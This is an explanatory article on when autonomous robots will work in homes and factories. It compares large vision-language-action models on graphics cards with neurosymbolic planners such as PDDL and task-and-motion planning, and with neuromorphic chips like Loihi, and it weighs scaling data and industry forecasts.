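# When robots will act on their own in the physical world, and whether neurosymbolic software and neuromorphic chips will drive them

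## Embodied agents, neurosymbolic software and neuromorphic chips

An embodied agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a drone or a car, choosing its actions without step-by-step human control. This excludes chatbots, which have no body, and remotely operated robots, because a person makes their choices. Factories have long used machines that repeat one motion in a fenced-off cell. It is harder to build a machine that works in an ordinary kitchen or street, and forecasters disagree widely about when such machines will arrive and what software and chips they will run on. Some expect large neural networks on ordinary chips to be enough. Others think the software will need explicit symbols and planning, which is the neurosymbolic proposal. A third group wants neuromorphic chips, which compute with brain-like pulses, and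 a fourth expects hands, bodies and training data to hold back every design.

Feedback separates an embodied agent from most other software. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of an August 2025 workshop, defines an embodied system as one that is autonomous and sits in a loop with its environment. Sensors bring information in, actuators (motors, grippers, wheels) change the surroundings, and the change alters what the sensors pick up next. The definition also covers animals and simulated bodies. Fellous and colleagues add that the loop always contains delays, so a capable system has to predict a little way ahead.

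### The control loop and its speeds

*Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a paper on training robots, includes a task in which a two-armed robot must clear two bowls from a table that also holds two plates and a cup. The right arm lifts the green bowl and passes it to the left arm, which sets it in a dish-drying basket. The robot then does the same with the blue bowl, stacking it on top of the green one. The bowls start in a different place each time.

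In each pass through the loop, cameras deliver an image and encoders in the joints report the angle of each arm. From these readings the software estimates the state of the world, including where the blue bowl's rim lies, how far away the gripper is, and whether the gripper already holds something. A policy, usually a trained neural network, then turns what the robot senses into its next movements. The motors carry out the command, the arm shifts a little, and the next image shows whether the bowl moved with it. In many learned robots, the state estimate exists only as numbers inside the network and can't be identified as a separate item. This is one of the things advocates of neurosymbolic design want to change.

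In *Neural Brain*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) call the cycle a closed loop of perception, cognition and action. Many impressive robot videos involve very little of it. The humanoid maker Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02*, its announcement of a new control system, that most humanoids that jump or dance replay motions worked out beforehand, and that the behaviour fails if an object shifts. Figure has a rival product to promote, but it is fair to ask of any robot video whether the robot is replaying motions or responding to its surroundings.

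Robots usually run several control loops at once, with slower loops setting targets for faster ones. Balance and contact require the fastest corrections. The lowest layer of Figure's system sends commands to the motors every millisecond. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) describes a humanoid whose policy runs every 20 milliseconds, above a motor interface that runs every 2 milliseconds.

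Moving an arm towards a bowl is slower, typically on a scale of tenths of a second. *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The VLA runs ten times a second on an NVIDIA graphics card, and each run produces a block of thirty future steps. The software blends each block into the one before and streams the result fifty times a second to the controller that moves the whole body, so the humanoid keeps moving while the VLA computes.

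Planning, such as choosing which bowl to fetch first, normally happens on a timescale of seconds or more. The humanoid in *HALO* (2026), which works with a person, combines all the layers. Its software plans a path once at the start of each episode, issues a new movement command every half second, and corrects balance every 20 milliseconds.

Update rates vary a good deal between systems. Figure's middle layer refreshes its joint targets every 5 milliseconds, twenty times as often as the VLA on the NVIDIA card. The order of the layers, from slow planning to fast control, varies less. A dissertation, *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), explains why: a planner that looks seconds ahead keeps the big decisions tractable, while a controller running hundreds or thousands of times a second corrects for bumps and slips. The dissertation acknowledges that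 a single network could in principle do the whole job. Fellous and colleagues count the layered design among the unsolved problems of robotics because engineers still tend to fix the layers by hand.

Judging a proposal for a robot's brain requires knowing which layer it would serve. A two-second delay from a symbolic planner does little harm at the top layer but would make the planner useless at the bottom. A chip's millisecond response time offers little benefit in a layer that makes one decision every ten seconds.

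### Why mistakes cost more than in software

A crashed program can usually restart from a saved copy, but when a robot drops a bowl, nothing restores the scene unless the robot can do it. *Beyond Policy Patches* records two typical failures in its table-clearing task: the right gripper misses the blue bowl's rim, or the left gripper takes a shallow hold during the handover and the bowl falls when the right one lets go.

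Clearing a table is also a long-horizon task, meaning one with many dependent steps, where an early mistake can spoil the rest. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) tests this with "Tidy the table", in which the robot must put waste in the correct bins and a wallet or sunglasses case in a storage basket, and every item must still be in its place at the end. A robot that knocks the wallet out of the basket while reaching for the last wrapper fails. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) measures the effect in bowl stacking. A learned policy averaged 0.77 with two bowls, 0.64 with three and 0.48 with four, and the fourth bowl scored zero every time. A different training method raised the averages to 0.85, 0.76 and 0.53, but they still fell with each added bowl.

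Small failure rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the robot never recovers from a failure, then *n* steps in a row succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Figure's demonstration of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher took 61 actions. At 99% per action, the whole run would succeed about 54% of the time, and at 95% only about 4%. Real robots can beat these figures by noticing a failed grasp and trying again, so recovery matters as much as the accuracy of each step, and perhaps more. Figure's humanoid recovered this way, and so does the four-legged robot with an arm in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026), which works through 51 ordered skills to move a container from one place to another.

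Robots also act on incomplete information. Fellous and colleagues describe the signals a robot has to handle as partial, noisy and ambiguous, among other faults. A robot's hand can hide the object it is reaching for, so Figure put extra cameras in the palms. In *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026) found that their drone did worse in real rooms than in simulation, partly because the real lens had a narrower view and so larger blind regions.

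Robots can also break things as they learn. In *The More the Merrier*, Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026) taught an arm to push an Ethernet plug into a socket, but had to print sockets with 2 millimetres of slack on each side because the last push risked snapping the plug. Trial and error is expensive when mistakes break things, so developers move much of the practice into simulation. Figure trained its balance network entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 environments running in parallel.

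### How the software is organised, and what chip it runs on

A neurosymbolic system joins neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or planning. In *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, a report on a July 2025 seminar, Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues describe the core as a learning part, which infers general patterns from instances, combined with a reasoning part, which works from general patterns back to instances. In the table task, a neural network would find the bowls in the image and record facts such as "the green bowl is in the basket" and "the right gripper is empty". A symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of actions from a described start to a described goal, would then pick the next action, and a learned skill would do the grasping.

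*Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, by Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) of Bosch, gives a factory example in which a robot fastens a screw. The camera model identifies the screw's thread as size M3 with a confidence of 0.70, and the design file gives the hole as M3 in aluminium, with certainty. A lookup table turns size and material into a torque limit of 0.6 newton-metres, and the planner lays out five actions: pick, align, insert, tighten, verify. The robot stops if the torque climbs too steeply during tightening, a sign that the threads have crossed. The approach is attractive because an inspector could read every one of these facts and limits. The paper offers the case as an illustration, not an experiment.

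Researchers disagree about which systems count as neurosymbolic. Hitzler and colleagues list as open questions whether the learning part must be neural and whether a large language model should count as neurosymbolic by itself. The second question affects how robots are classified. *Beyond Decoupled Control* puts a language model above its VLA to plan the route, and the language model certainly handles words. If handling words is enough, nearly every recent robot that takes written instructions is neurosymbolic and the forecasts lose their meaning. The term is more useful if it covers only systems with facts, rules or plans that a separate program can read and check.

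Neuromorphic chips are hardware modeled on neurons. An ordinary processor moves numbers back and forth between memory and the circuits that do arithmetic, while a neuromorphic chip keeps memory beside computation and works mainly when pulses arrive. The best-known examples in robotics are Intel's Loihi research chips. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (Stewart, Leontie and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation as a network of cores with no shared clock, driven entirely by events. Neuromorphic chips commonly run spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses over time instead of continuous numbers at every step. The chips are a natural match for event cameras, in which each pixel signals a change in brightness when it happens. An event camera detects almost nothing in a still scene, so Eames and colleagues had to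 attach a small vibrating motor to theirs to make the motionless sockets show up.

A robot's software design and its chip can be changed independently. Stewart and colleagues trained a controller for a free-flying space station robot in the usual way, as a small network with two hidden layers, then converted it into pulse form and ran it on Loihi 2 to steer a simulated robot. This changed the chip but kept the software's design. *NS-VLA* (2026) changes the software instead, comparing VLAs with and without added symbolic structure on the same arm, with the same cameras and tasks. Robots can therefore be sorted into four kinds, according to whether their software is neurosymbolic and whether their chip is neuromorphic.

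| | Ordinary chip | Neuromorphic chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned networks only** | *Beyond Decoupled Control*: a humanoid that walks to a counter, grasps and delivers objects, and pushes chairs | Jiang and colleagues: a drone that flies around obstacles to a target |
| **Networks joined to symbols** | *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*: a four-legged robot with an arm that moves containers | Eames and colleagues: an arm that finds the right socket and inserts a plug (tested in parts) |

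The evidence in the right-hand column is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues' drone reached its target in seven of ten indoor flights and nine of ten outdoor ones, but its vision networks ran on an ordinary NVIDIA board. Only the network that chose where to fly next ran on a Loihi chip, which sat off the drone, beside a host computer, and exchanged data with the aircraft over a wireless link.

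Almost no work on robots combines neurosymbolic software with neuromorphic chips. Eames and colleagues built a state machine out of spiking neurons, with explicit stages (search for the socket, descend towards it) and explicit conditions for moving between them. It is debatable whether this is fully symbolic, since engineers fixed the sequence in advance and the system doesn't search for a plan. The hardware evidence is also partial. The complete network ran on a Loihi 2 chip, but only on recorded camera data, with no robot attached. A simulated arm attempted the search and descent using software that imitated the chip. On the real arm, the team tested only the key components. Most of these also ran on imitated hardware, though an older Loihi chip handled the final insertion.

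### Three milestones for a forecast

"When will robots clear tables?" has at least three answers, depending on which milestone is meant. A laboratory demonstration means the technology has worked once under test. A product means a company sells it and customers use it. A dominant design means makers build most new robots that way.

Kitchen robots have passed the first milestone. Figure's humanoid worked on a dishwasher for four minutes with no human help. It is less clear whether they have passed the second. In *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, a June report in the Global Times newspaper, Shen and Du (2026) described a robot that cleared a table and loaded a dishwasher in a model apartment, with a first batch of 100 machines in household testing. Such a trial goes beyond a demonstration, but it does not make the robot a product. MarketWatch's *Can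 a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a humanoid home-cleaning service from Tau that customers can already pay for. Tau keeps the price low in exchange for training data, but its staff steer the robots from its headquarters, so they are not yet embodied agents. Wider adoption would have to come before any design could dominate the home, and experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) said it would take years.

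Two forecasts can therefore seem to contradict each other and both be right. Fellous and colleagues listed what neuromorphic research might deliver, with dates counted roughly from their 2025 workshop. The list puts wearable devices with neuromorphic computing, such as glasses and health monitors, within five years, or by about 2030. It puts mass production of neuromorphic chips at least twenty years away, or around 2045 at the earliest. Neither entry mentions robots. The dates differ because the first is for a product and the second is for manufacture on the scale a dominant design would need, although a factory could make millions of such chips and still supply only a minority of robots. Fellous and colleagues call the list a wish list as well as a projection, and they warn that the five-year aims may prove too optimistic and the longer ones too cautious.

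## The case that large learned models on ordinary chips will come first

Chatbots improved largely because developers trained bigger networks on more data, and many robot makers expect their machines to improve the same way. On this view, training will make neurosymbolic software's symbols and planners unnecessary, and graphics cards already do the job neuromorphic chips are meant to do.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this position in *π0*, a paper on the VLA of that name that they built at Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up. They argue by analogy with image recognition. Software for recognising birds will probably work better if it is trained on all sorts of images and then specialised than if it is trained on birds alone. A robot meant for laundry should likewise start with data from many robots and many chores. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggested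 in *ScaleVLA* that the knowledge better robots need "may already exist within frontier VLMs". These are the most capable vision-language models of their day, networks trained on images and text.

### From a camera image to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually begins as a vision-language model (VLM) trained for other purposes. Black and colleagues started with PaliGemma, an open model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The model receives two or three camera images and an instruction such as "put the green bowl in the basket", converts pieces of both into lists of numbers in a common format, and processes them together. It already has whatever it learned about bowls and baskets from the web before any training on robot data.

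Web pages and photographs rarely record which motor commands lift a bowl, so developers add robot demonstrations. Typically a person steers the robot by remote control while it records images, joint angles and movements. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, from seven kinds of robot and 68 tasks, plus a public collection from 22 robots. They wanted clumsy demonstrations as well as good ones, because a network trained only on skilled demonstrations sees few mistakes and doesn't learn to recover from them. They therefore trained first on the broad, uneven mixture and then on a smaller set of skilled demonstrations.

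Robots with different bodies can share a network if developers pad their data to a common shape. In *Rho* (2026), every robot's state and movements fit into lists of up to 32 numbers, and training ignores the padding.

The network predicts movements in blocks. π0 outputs 50 at once, enough for one second of motion at 50 commands a second. In one simulated test by Yu and colleagues, the network predicted 16 movements and the robot carried out eight before the network made a new prediction from updated observations. Longer blocks give a slow network more time to compute, but the robot reacts later if, for example, a bowl slips.

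According to *EgoStudy* (2026), early VLAs such as RT-2 and OpenVLA generated movements from a fixed vocabulary, much as a chatbot generates words. Many newer ones use a separate part, called the action expert or action head, trained by flow matching, a variant of the diffusion method behind image generators. The action head starts from random noise and turns it into a movement, which helps when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right. A network trained to give a single best answer would average the two and hit the cup. The action head can produce either path, depending on the noise.

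For training, let *A* be a block of movements from a demonstration, written as numbers, and let *ε* be a block of the same size filled with random numbers. The software picks a value *τ* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*X* = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture *X* is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. (*τ* has nothing to do with the robot's clock.) As *τ* rises, *X* travels in a straight line at the constant velocity *A* − *ε*. The action head has to guess that velocity from the mixture, and training reduces its average squared error:

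*L*(*θ*) = E ‖ *v*(*X*, *τ*, *Z*, *s*, *e*) − (*A* − *ε*) ‖²

*L* is the error to be minimised, *v* is the action head's prediction and *θ* are the weights that training adjusts. *Z* is the set of features the VLM computes from the images and the instruction, *s* is the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and *e* identifies the kind of robot. E is the average over demonstrations, noise samples and values of *τ*. Yu and colleagues use this version, and other popular VLAs use close variants.

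A working robot has no demonstration to aim at, so its action head follows its own estimate of the velocity, *v*. It starts from noise at *τ* = 0 and repeatedly replaces *X* with *X* + *δv*, where *δ* is a small step size. Suppose the noise for one joint is −0.4 and the right value is 0.8. The velocity is then 1.2, and four steps of size 0.25 move the value to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8. A real action head has to estimate an average over all the demonstrations that fit the current mixture, so its path can bend, and it needs several steps to follow the bend. Yu and colleagues use four steps, Black and colleagues use ten, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, uses five. The large VLM runs only once per block, because the images and the instruction stay the same throughout.

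### Slow reasoning and fast movement

Large networks reason better than small ones but take longer to answer, so many recent designs divide the work. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a successor to π0 in which a VLM with four billion parameters predicts the next sub-task as text, and an action expert with 860 million parameters produces joint and gripper commands for 50 time steps a second. The VLM predicts sub-tasks less often than the action expert produces movements, and training does not use the action expert's errors to adjust the rest of the network. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 divides the work similarly. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes it as two systems, a VLM that extracts features and an action head that generates movement from them.

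A written sub-task such as "pick up the green bowl" resembles a symbol, but no separate program has to check it, so the design is not neurosymbolic in the narrower sense. If robots of this kind come first, they may plan in words that people can read, having learned to plan from data.

Yu and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, can handle objects by trying, looking and correcting, but that this much reasoning makes each decision slow and costly. ScaleVLA instead reads a large model's internal features once per block, without waiting for it to produce text. *EgoStudy* describes other designs, including policies built on networks that predict video. Developers haven't settled on one design, but all of these are learned networks.

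### The argument from scale

The case for useful robots arriving soon rests on four premises:

1. General methods trained on broad data have beaten hand-built structure in other fields.
2. Robot performance improves predictably as training data grow.
3. Robots in use produce more data.
4. Better general models make better robot models.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect robots to keep improving even if nobody has another good idea.

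Black and colleagues observe that in language and vision, models trained on varied data tend to outperform narrowly tailored ones. But Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that approaches which succeeded for language do not work for robotics, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review. At Davos in January, he said that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. The same article describes current robots as capable on tasks they have seen and highly likely to fail on anything else.

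Defenders can reply that robots have begun to combine learned skills in new ways. In simulated kitchens, Xiaomi's VLA completed 32% of multi-step tasks that combined steps in ways absent from its training, compared with 15% for the best earlier method. Such results need careful interpretation. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had apparently not been trained on, but its makers then searched their recordings and turned up a few involving air fryers, which may have helped.

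The analogy also has a gap, because Black and colleagues' examples compare broad training with narrow training rather than networks with planners. An engineer could accept everything they say about birds and still attach a planner to a broadly trained network.

### How much more data helps

Researchers have documented scaling laws for language models, in which error falls roughly as a fixed power of the amount of data or the size of the network. A developer can therefore estimate how much a larger training run will reduce error before paying for it. Robotics has no settled equivalent. *RoboJEPA* (October 2026) calls robot scaling laws "largely an open question" because good interaction data are scarce. It sets out to establish such laws for world models, which predict how an action will change the scene. World models are distinct from policies, which choose the robot's actions.

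In recent experiments, robot models have kept improving as they trained on more data. In January, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reported training on real recordings from nine robot platforms, with performance still climbing at 20,000 hours. For its July experiment, Xiaomi trained versions of a five-billion-parameter model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of recordings, then gave every version the same further training on robot data. The team measured success on real robots in rooms they had never seen, where they had to store shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa.

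| Hours of recordings in the first stage of training | Success in unseen rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 | 53% |
| About 10,000 | 69% |
| About 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of data doubled the success rate, while the last 10,000 added six percentage points. More data still helps, but each further point takes more of it. If every doubling kept adding six points, reaching 95% would take about ten times as much data, or 200,000 hours, and gains usually shrink as the rate nears 100%. At 95%, a robot would still fail at each chore one time in twenty. The robots had also practised these chores elsewhere, so the experiment tested them in new rooms and with new objects, but not on new kinds of work.

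Bigger networks also helped. With the same recordings, the success rate rose from 61% for Xiaomi's smallest model to 75% for a larger one and 79% for one about four times the size of the smallest. Prediction error differed less between model sizes than between amounts of data, and the team concluded that data volume was the main bottleneck. These results support expecting steady improvement, but nobody can yet use them to calculate the year in which a robot will be reliable enough to sell.

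### Where the data will come from

One objection is that robots have no source of training data comparable to the web. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train Meta's Llama language model with the roughly one million episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot data. The units don't match, since one episode contains many images and movements, but the difference is still enormous. Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics goes further and thinks it is fundamentally flawed to assume that more training data is the answer.

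Xiaomi responded to the shortage by collecting most of its data without robots. People used hand-held grippers fitted with sensors in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors, and recorded over 100,000 hours of data, ten times what Black and colleagues had gathered on robots two years earlier. Another AI model then labelled all of it in about two weeks. The second stage of training still used more than 7,200 hours of data from Xiaomi's own robots to transfer the skill from hand-held grippers to robot arms. None of this answers Hurst's objection, which is to the approach rather than the amount of data.

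Supporters also expect robots to produce training data as they work. *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) describes how this happens with Neo, 1X's $20,000 home humanoid. When a chore gets tricky, an employee wearing a virtual reality headset takes over, and the company records the session for future learning. These recordings demonstrate how to handle difficult chores, but making them takes employees' time.

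A more serious weakness is that many humanoids produce data instead of doing useful work. The Economist reported that up to 70% of the humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026, around 13,000 machines, may have gone to data-collection centres. About four-fifths of the centres have state backing, and in many, local governments buy the robots and sell the data back to companies. So a data loop exists, but public money funds much of it, and customers may be slow to replace that money. *Physical AI*, by the venture investor Palihapitiya (2026), cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US work time.

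A network learns just as well from subsidised recordings, so the subsidies don't refute the premise. But they make the premise depend on governments and investors continuing to pay until robots can earn enough to cover their costs.

### Whether better general models make better robots

To test this, Yu and colleagues attached action heads of the same design to VLMs ranging from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, keeping the demonstrations and training budget fixed. They did not adjust the VLMs, so any gain had to come from what each already represented. On simulated tasks with altered objects or scenes, the largest model averaged 45.1% success and the best smaller one 31.3%. The largest model also needed fewer demonstrations. With 10 per task it reached 87.8% on one set of tasks, while a 2-billion-parameter model given 50 reached 85.6%. On a real two-armed robot, the largest model plugged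 in a charger in nine of ten trials and the small model in four of ten. The gains came mainly in lining up and inserting the plug.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that size alone produced them. On the altered tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family averaged 22.8%, worse than the 29.3% averaged by the family's 2-billion-parameter model. The 552-billion-parameter model was made by a different developer, DeepSeek, and has a different internal design, so its advantage could come from better training as much as from scale. That would still fit the premise, which is about better general models and not just bigger ones. Ten trials with a charger is also a small sample.

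The main practical objection is the cost of the hardware. ScaleVLA needs four of NVIDIA's H200 data-centre cards, far more hardware than anyone would normally put inside a humanoid. Speed was less of a problem. The large model has 276 times the parameters of the small one, but in a simulated test it took only 1.9 times as long per block, 216 milliseconds against 115, because it activates only a fraction of its parameters at a time. On the real robot each block took 384 milliseconds. The robot still completed its successful charger runs faster than one using a smaller VLA, with a median of 114 seconds against 132, because it fumbled less with the plug.

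If the premise holds, robot makers inherit progress that other people pay for, and any acceleration of AI research would reach robots as well.

### Dated forecasts and who makes them

Most of the dates attached to this case come from people with a commercial interest in it. Jensen Huang is chief executive of NVIDIA, whose chips train and run many of these networks. When asked at the CES trade show in January 2026 how long humanoid robots would take to match human-level ability, he replied, "This year" (TechSpot, 2026). Neither the question nor the answer named a task or a test, so the forecast is hard to check, but taken literally it means by the end of 2026. Huang had already said in 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner. By January 2026 he was calling it "nearly here", as Goldman (2026) noted in the Fortune article *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the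 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics*.

In the same week, NVIDIA (2026) released new robot models and a computing module, and listed Boston Dynamics, LG Electronics and others as building on its technology. NVIDIA can profit no matter which robot maker succeeds, as long as that maker uses learned models on chips like NVIDIA's.

According to *Media Monitor*, Elon Musk has predicted that his own company's humanoid robot, Tesla's Optimus, could become "the biggest product ever made", that it might cost only $20,000, and that the public might be able to buy one before 2028. This hedged forecast doesn't cover what the robot will do without help. On 21 October 2026, according to Palihapitiya, Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production in Fremont on a line designed to build a million Optimus robots a year.

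The investment bank Morgan Stanley projects nearly one billion humanoids by 2050, in a market worth more than $5 trillion, according to *Media Monitor*. AFP's *Rise of the robots* (2025) gave the bank's projection as more than a billion. The Fremont line would need about a thousand years at full capacity to build that many. The forecast is about how many humanoids there will be, and they could run on any kind of software or chip. Morgan Stanley makes no robots, but investment banks earn fees when companies raise money and clients trade shares, and an exciting forecast encourages both.

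The Economist, which sells neither robots nor chips, published a briefing on 26 November 2026, *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026), whose headline adds "sooner than you think". The line beneath it reads "Their first destination may be the home" but gives no year. The magazine also found that humanoids are still too unreliable, fragile and expensive to replace workers on a large scale, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of its reporting. Hurst, whose company's humanoids move bins, estimates that robots will need another ten years before they do useful work in homes.

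## The case that robots need symbols and planning

Advocates of neurosymbolic robots point to the mistakes chatbots still make, despite the rapid improvement that supporters of large learned models cite. Matthias Scheutz, who runs a robotics laboratory at Tufts University, argues in the university's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* that VLAs can make similar errors because they "act on statistical results from large training sets of similar scenarios". Explicit rules, he says, reduce trial and error during training.

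Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, argues in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that networks should recognise patterns and older symbolic methods should help with planning and reasoning. His main evidence is a Tufts experiment, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), in which a planner with learned skills beat versions of the π0 VLA at a block-moving form of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Marcus concedes that the winning system was purpose-built and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea".

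Symbols also let a robot cover many situations with a few general descriptions of actions. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) describes a kitchen with one robot, a pizza, a book and four locations. The robot can be in 4 places, the pizza and the book can each be in 5 (counting the gripper), the gripper has 3 possible contents, and the pizza is either cooked or not. That makes 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 600 combinations, and each new object multiplies the total by at least five. Five descriptions cover all 600: move empty-handed, move while holding something, pick, place and cook. They apply to every combination from the start, whereas a neural network has to generalise from the combinations in its training data.

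The usual objection is the record of general methods beating hand-built structure, known as the "bitter lesson". Chess is a standard example, but Scientific American notes that Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Chess suits this combination unusually well because the program has the exact rules and the position of every piece, whereas a robot in a kitchen has no exact rules and no complete record of where things are.

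### Stacking blocks with a planner

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a small problem that shows how a planner works. Five blocks are stacked in one tower, in the order b5, b3, b4, b2, b1 from top to bottom. The robot must rearrange them so that b4 is on b1, b1 is on b2, and b3 is on b5. It can hold only one block at a time, and each block has room for only one other directly on top.

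Planners usually read such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits them into two files. The problem file lists the objects, the facts true at the start and the goal. The domain file lists the kinds of fact that can be true, called predicates, and the operators, which describe the actions. A standard operator for putting one block on another looks like this:

```
(:action stack
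  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The question marks indicate placeholders, so this one operator covers every pair of blocks. Before the action, the robot must be holding *x*, and *y* must be clear, meaning nothing rests on it. Afterwards, *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear and the arm is empty. The last line removes the two facts that are no longer true, and the planner treats everything else as unchanged.

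The planner then searches through possible actions. At the start only b5 is clear, so the only legal action is to lift it off b3. The robot could next put b5 on the table or back on b3, and the planner works out which facts would hold in each case. It keeps extending this tree until it reaches a state that contains every goal fact. Because the tree grows quickly, many planners solve a simplified version of the problem to estimate how far each state is from the goal, and explore the closest states first.

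The solution has six moves: b5 to the table, b3 onto b5, b4 to the table, b2 to the table, b1 onto b2, b4 onto b1. GPT-4, the language model in the 2023 experiment, proposed the same moves except for the fourth, where it put b2 on b5 even though b3 was already there. A planner can't make that mistake, because `(clear b5)` is false at that point. Most planners of this kind are also guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, given enough time. But these guarantees apply only to the problem as described, so if the problem file leaves out a block, a logically correct plan can still fail on the real table.

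Learned skills then carry out the plan. For their experiment, Duggan and colleagues adapted a method from *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The method gives each operator its own learned policy. To move block b3 onto block b5, the software gives the policy only the positions of those two blocks relative to the gripper. It also divides the skill into four stages (reach, grasp, carry, release), each with a small network and a learned test for when to stop. This reduces the training needed because, as Scheutz told Tech Briefs, "we only have to train the sub-skills."

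Finally, the robot should check that each step worked. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) represents the robot's program as a behaviour tree, a branching structure of actions and conditions. One condition, `is_grasped`, checks whether an object is in the gripper. If the check fails, the program switches to a recovery branch instead of moving the empty gripper to the object's destination.

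### From Shakey to task and motion planning

The operator above follows a pattern more than fifty years old. Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute, was the first robot with a planner. The planner, called STRIPS, described actions by their preconditions and effects. Engineers had to write Shakey's model of the world by hand, and this reliance on handwritten models remains the main complaint about symbolic robots.

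A plan for blocks also leaves out where to grip each block and how to move the arm without hitting anything. A separate program can't always fill in those details afterward, because geometry can change the plan itself. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a robot that must put a pot on a burner where a kettle already stands. No arm movement can put the pot there while the kettle is in the way, so the robot must plan to move the kettle first. Task and motion planning chooses the actions and the movements together. Its operators include numbers as well as facts. To pick up a pot, for example, the planner must find an arm position, a pot position and a grip that fit one another.

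*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version. A robot arm had to serve peanut butter crackers on each of two trays, with a drink can blocking one of the packets. Pretrained networks estimate depth, outline the objects and generate possible grips. A vision-language model identifies the right crackers and writes the goal as facts, such as "the left packet is on the left tray". The planner lists possible sequences of actions, leaving the grips and positions blank, then tries many candidate values for them at once on a graphics card. Every sequence that starts by grabbing the blocked packet fails, so the planner chooses a longer one that moves the can first.

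Shen and colleagues claim three advantages for this design. First, engineers can replace one part without retraining the rest, and can trace a failure to the part responsible. Second, the system needs no robot training data. Third, new skills combine automatically with old ones. Adding whiteboard wiping required two predicates, one operator and one controller, and took less than a day. Teaching a VLA to wipe would normally require new demonstrations.

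The system's greatest weakness is that it looks once, plans, and moves without looking again. Slipped or missed grips caused 31 of the 55 failures the team traced. Shen and colleagues suggest using VLAs as the skills underneath the planner, since a VLA processes new camera images as it moves and can try again. Someone would still have to specify what each VLA skill requires and what it changes, or the software would have to learn it.

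### Other ways to join networks and symbols

The most direct design puts a planner above learned skills. In LLM+P, a language model instead writes the problem file and a planner solves it. Liu and colleagues reasoned that language models were bad at planning but good at translation, and that writing PDDL, the planner's input language, was a form of translation. On the block problem, GPT-4's first file used a made-up predicate and omitted the fact that b1 was on the table. After seeing one worked example, it wrote a file the planner could solve. A human expert still had to write the domain file with all the operators.

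The premise that language models plan badly is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) reports tests on 360 new PDDL problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5, an older model, solved none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random letters, Gemini still solved 231, so it wasn't relying only on familiar words.

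This weakens the case for planners more than the case for symbols. Every model in the test received the operators already written in PDDL, and a separate program checked every plan. A robot could plan with a language model and still depend on explicit facts and rules to catch the model's mistakes. Conventional planners also still need far less computing power. They often finish in seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of graphics cards.

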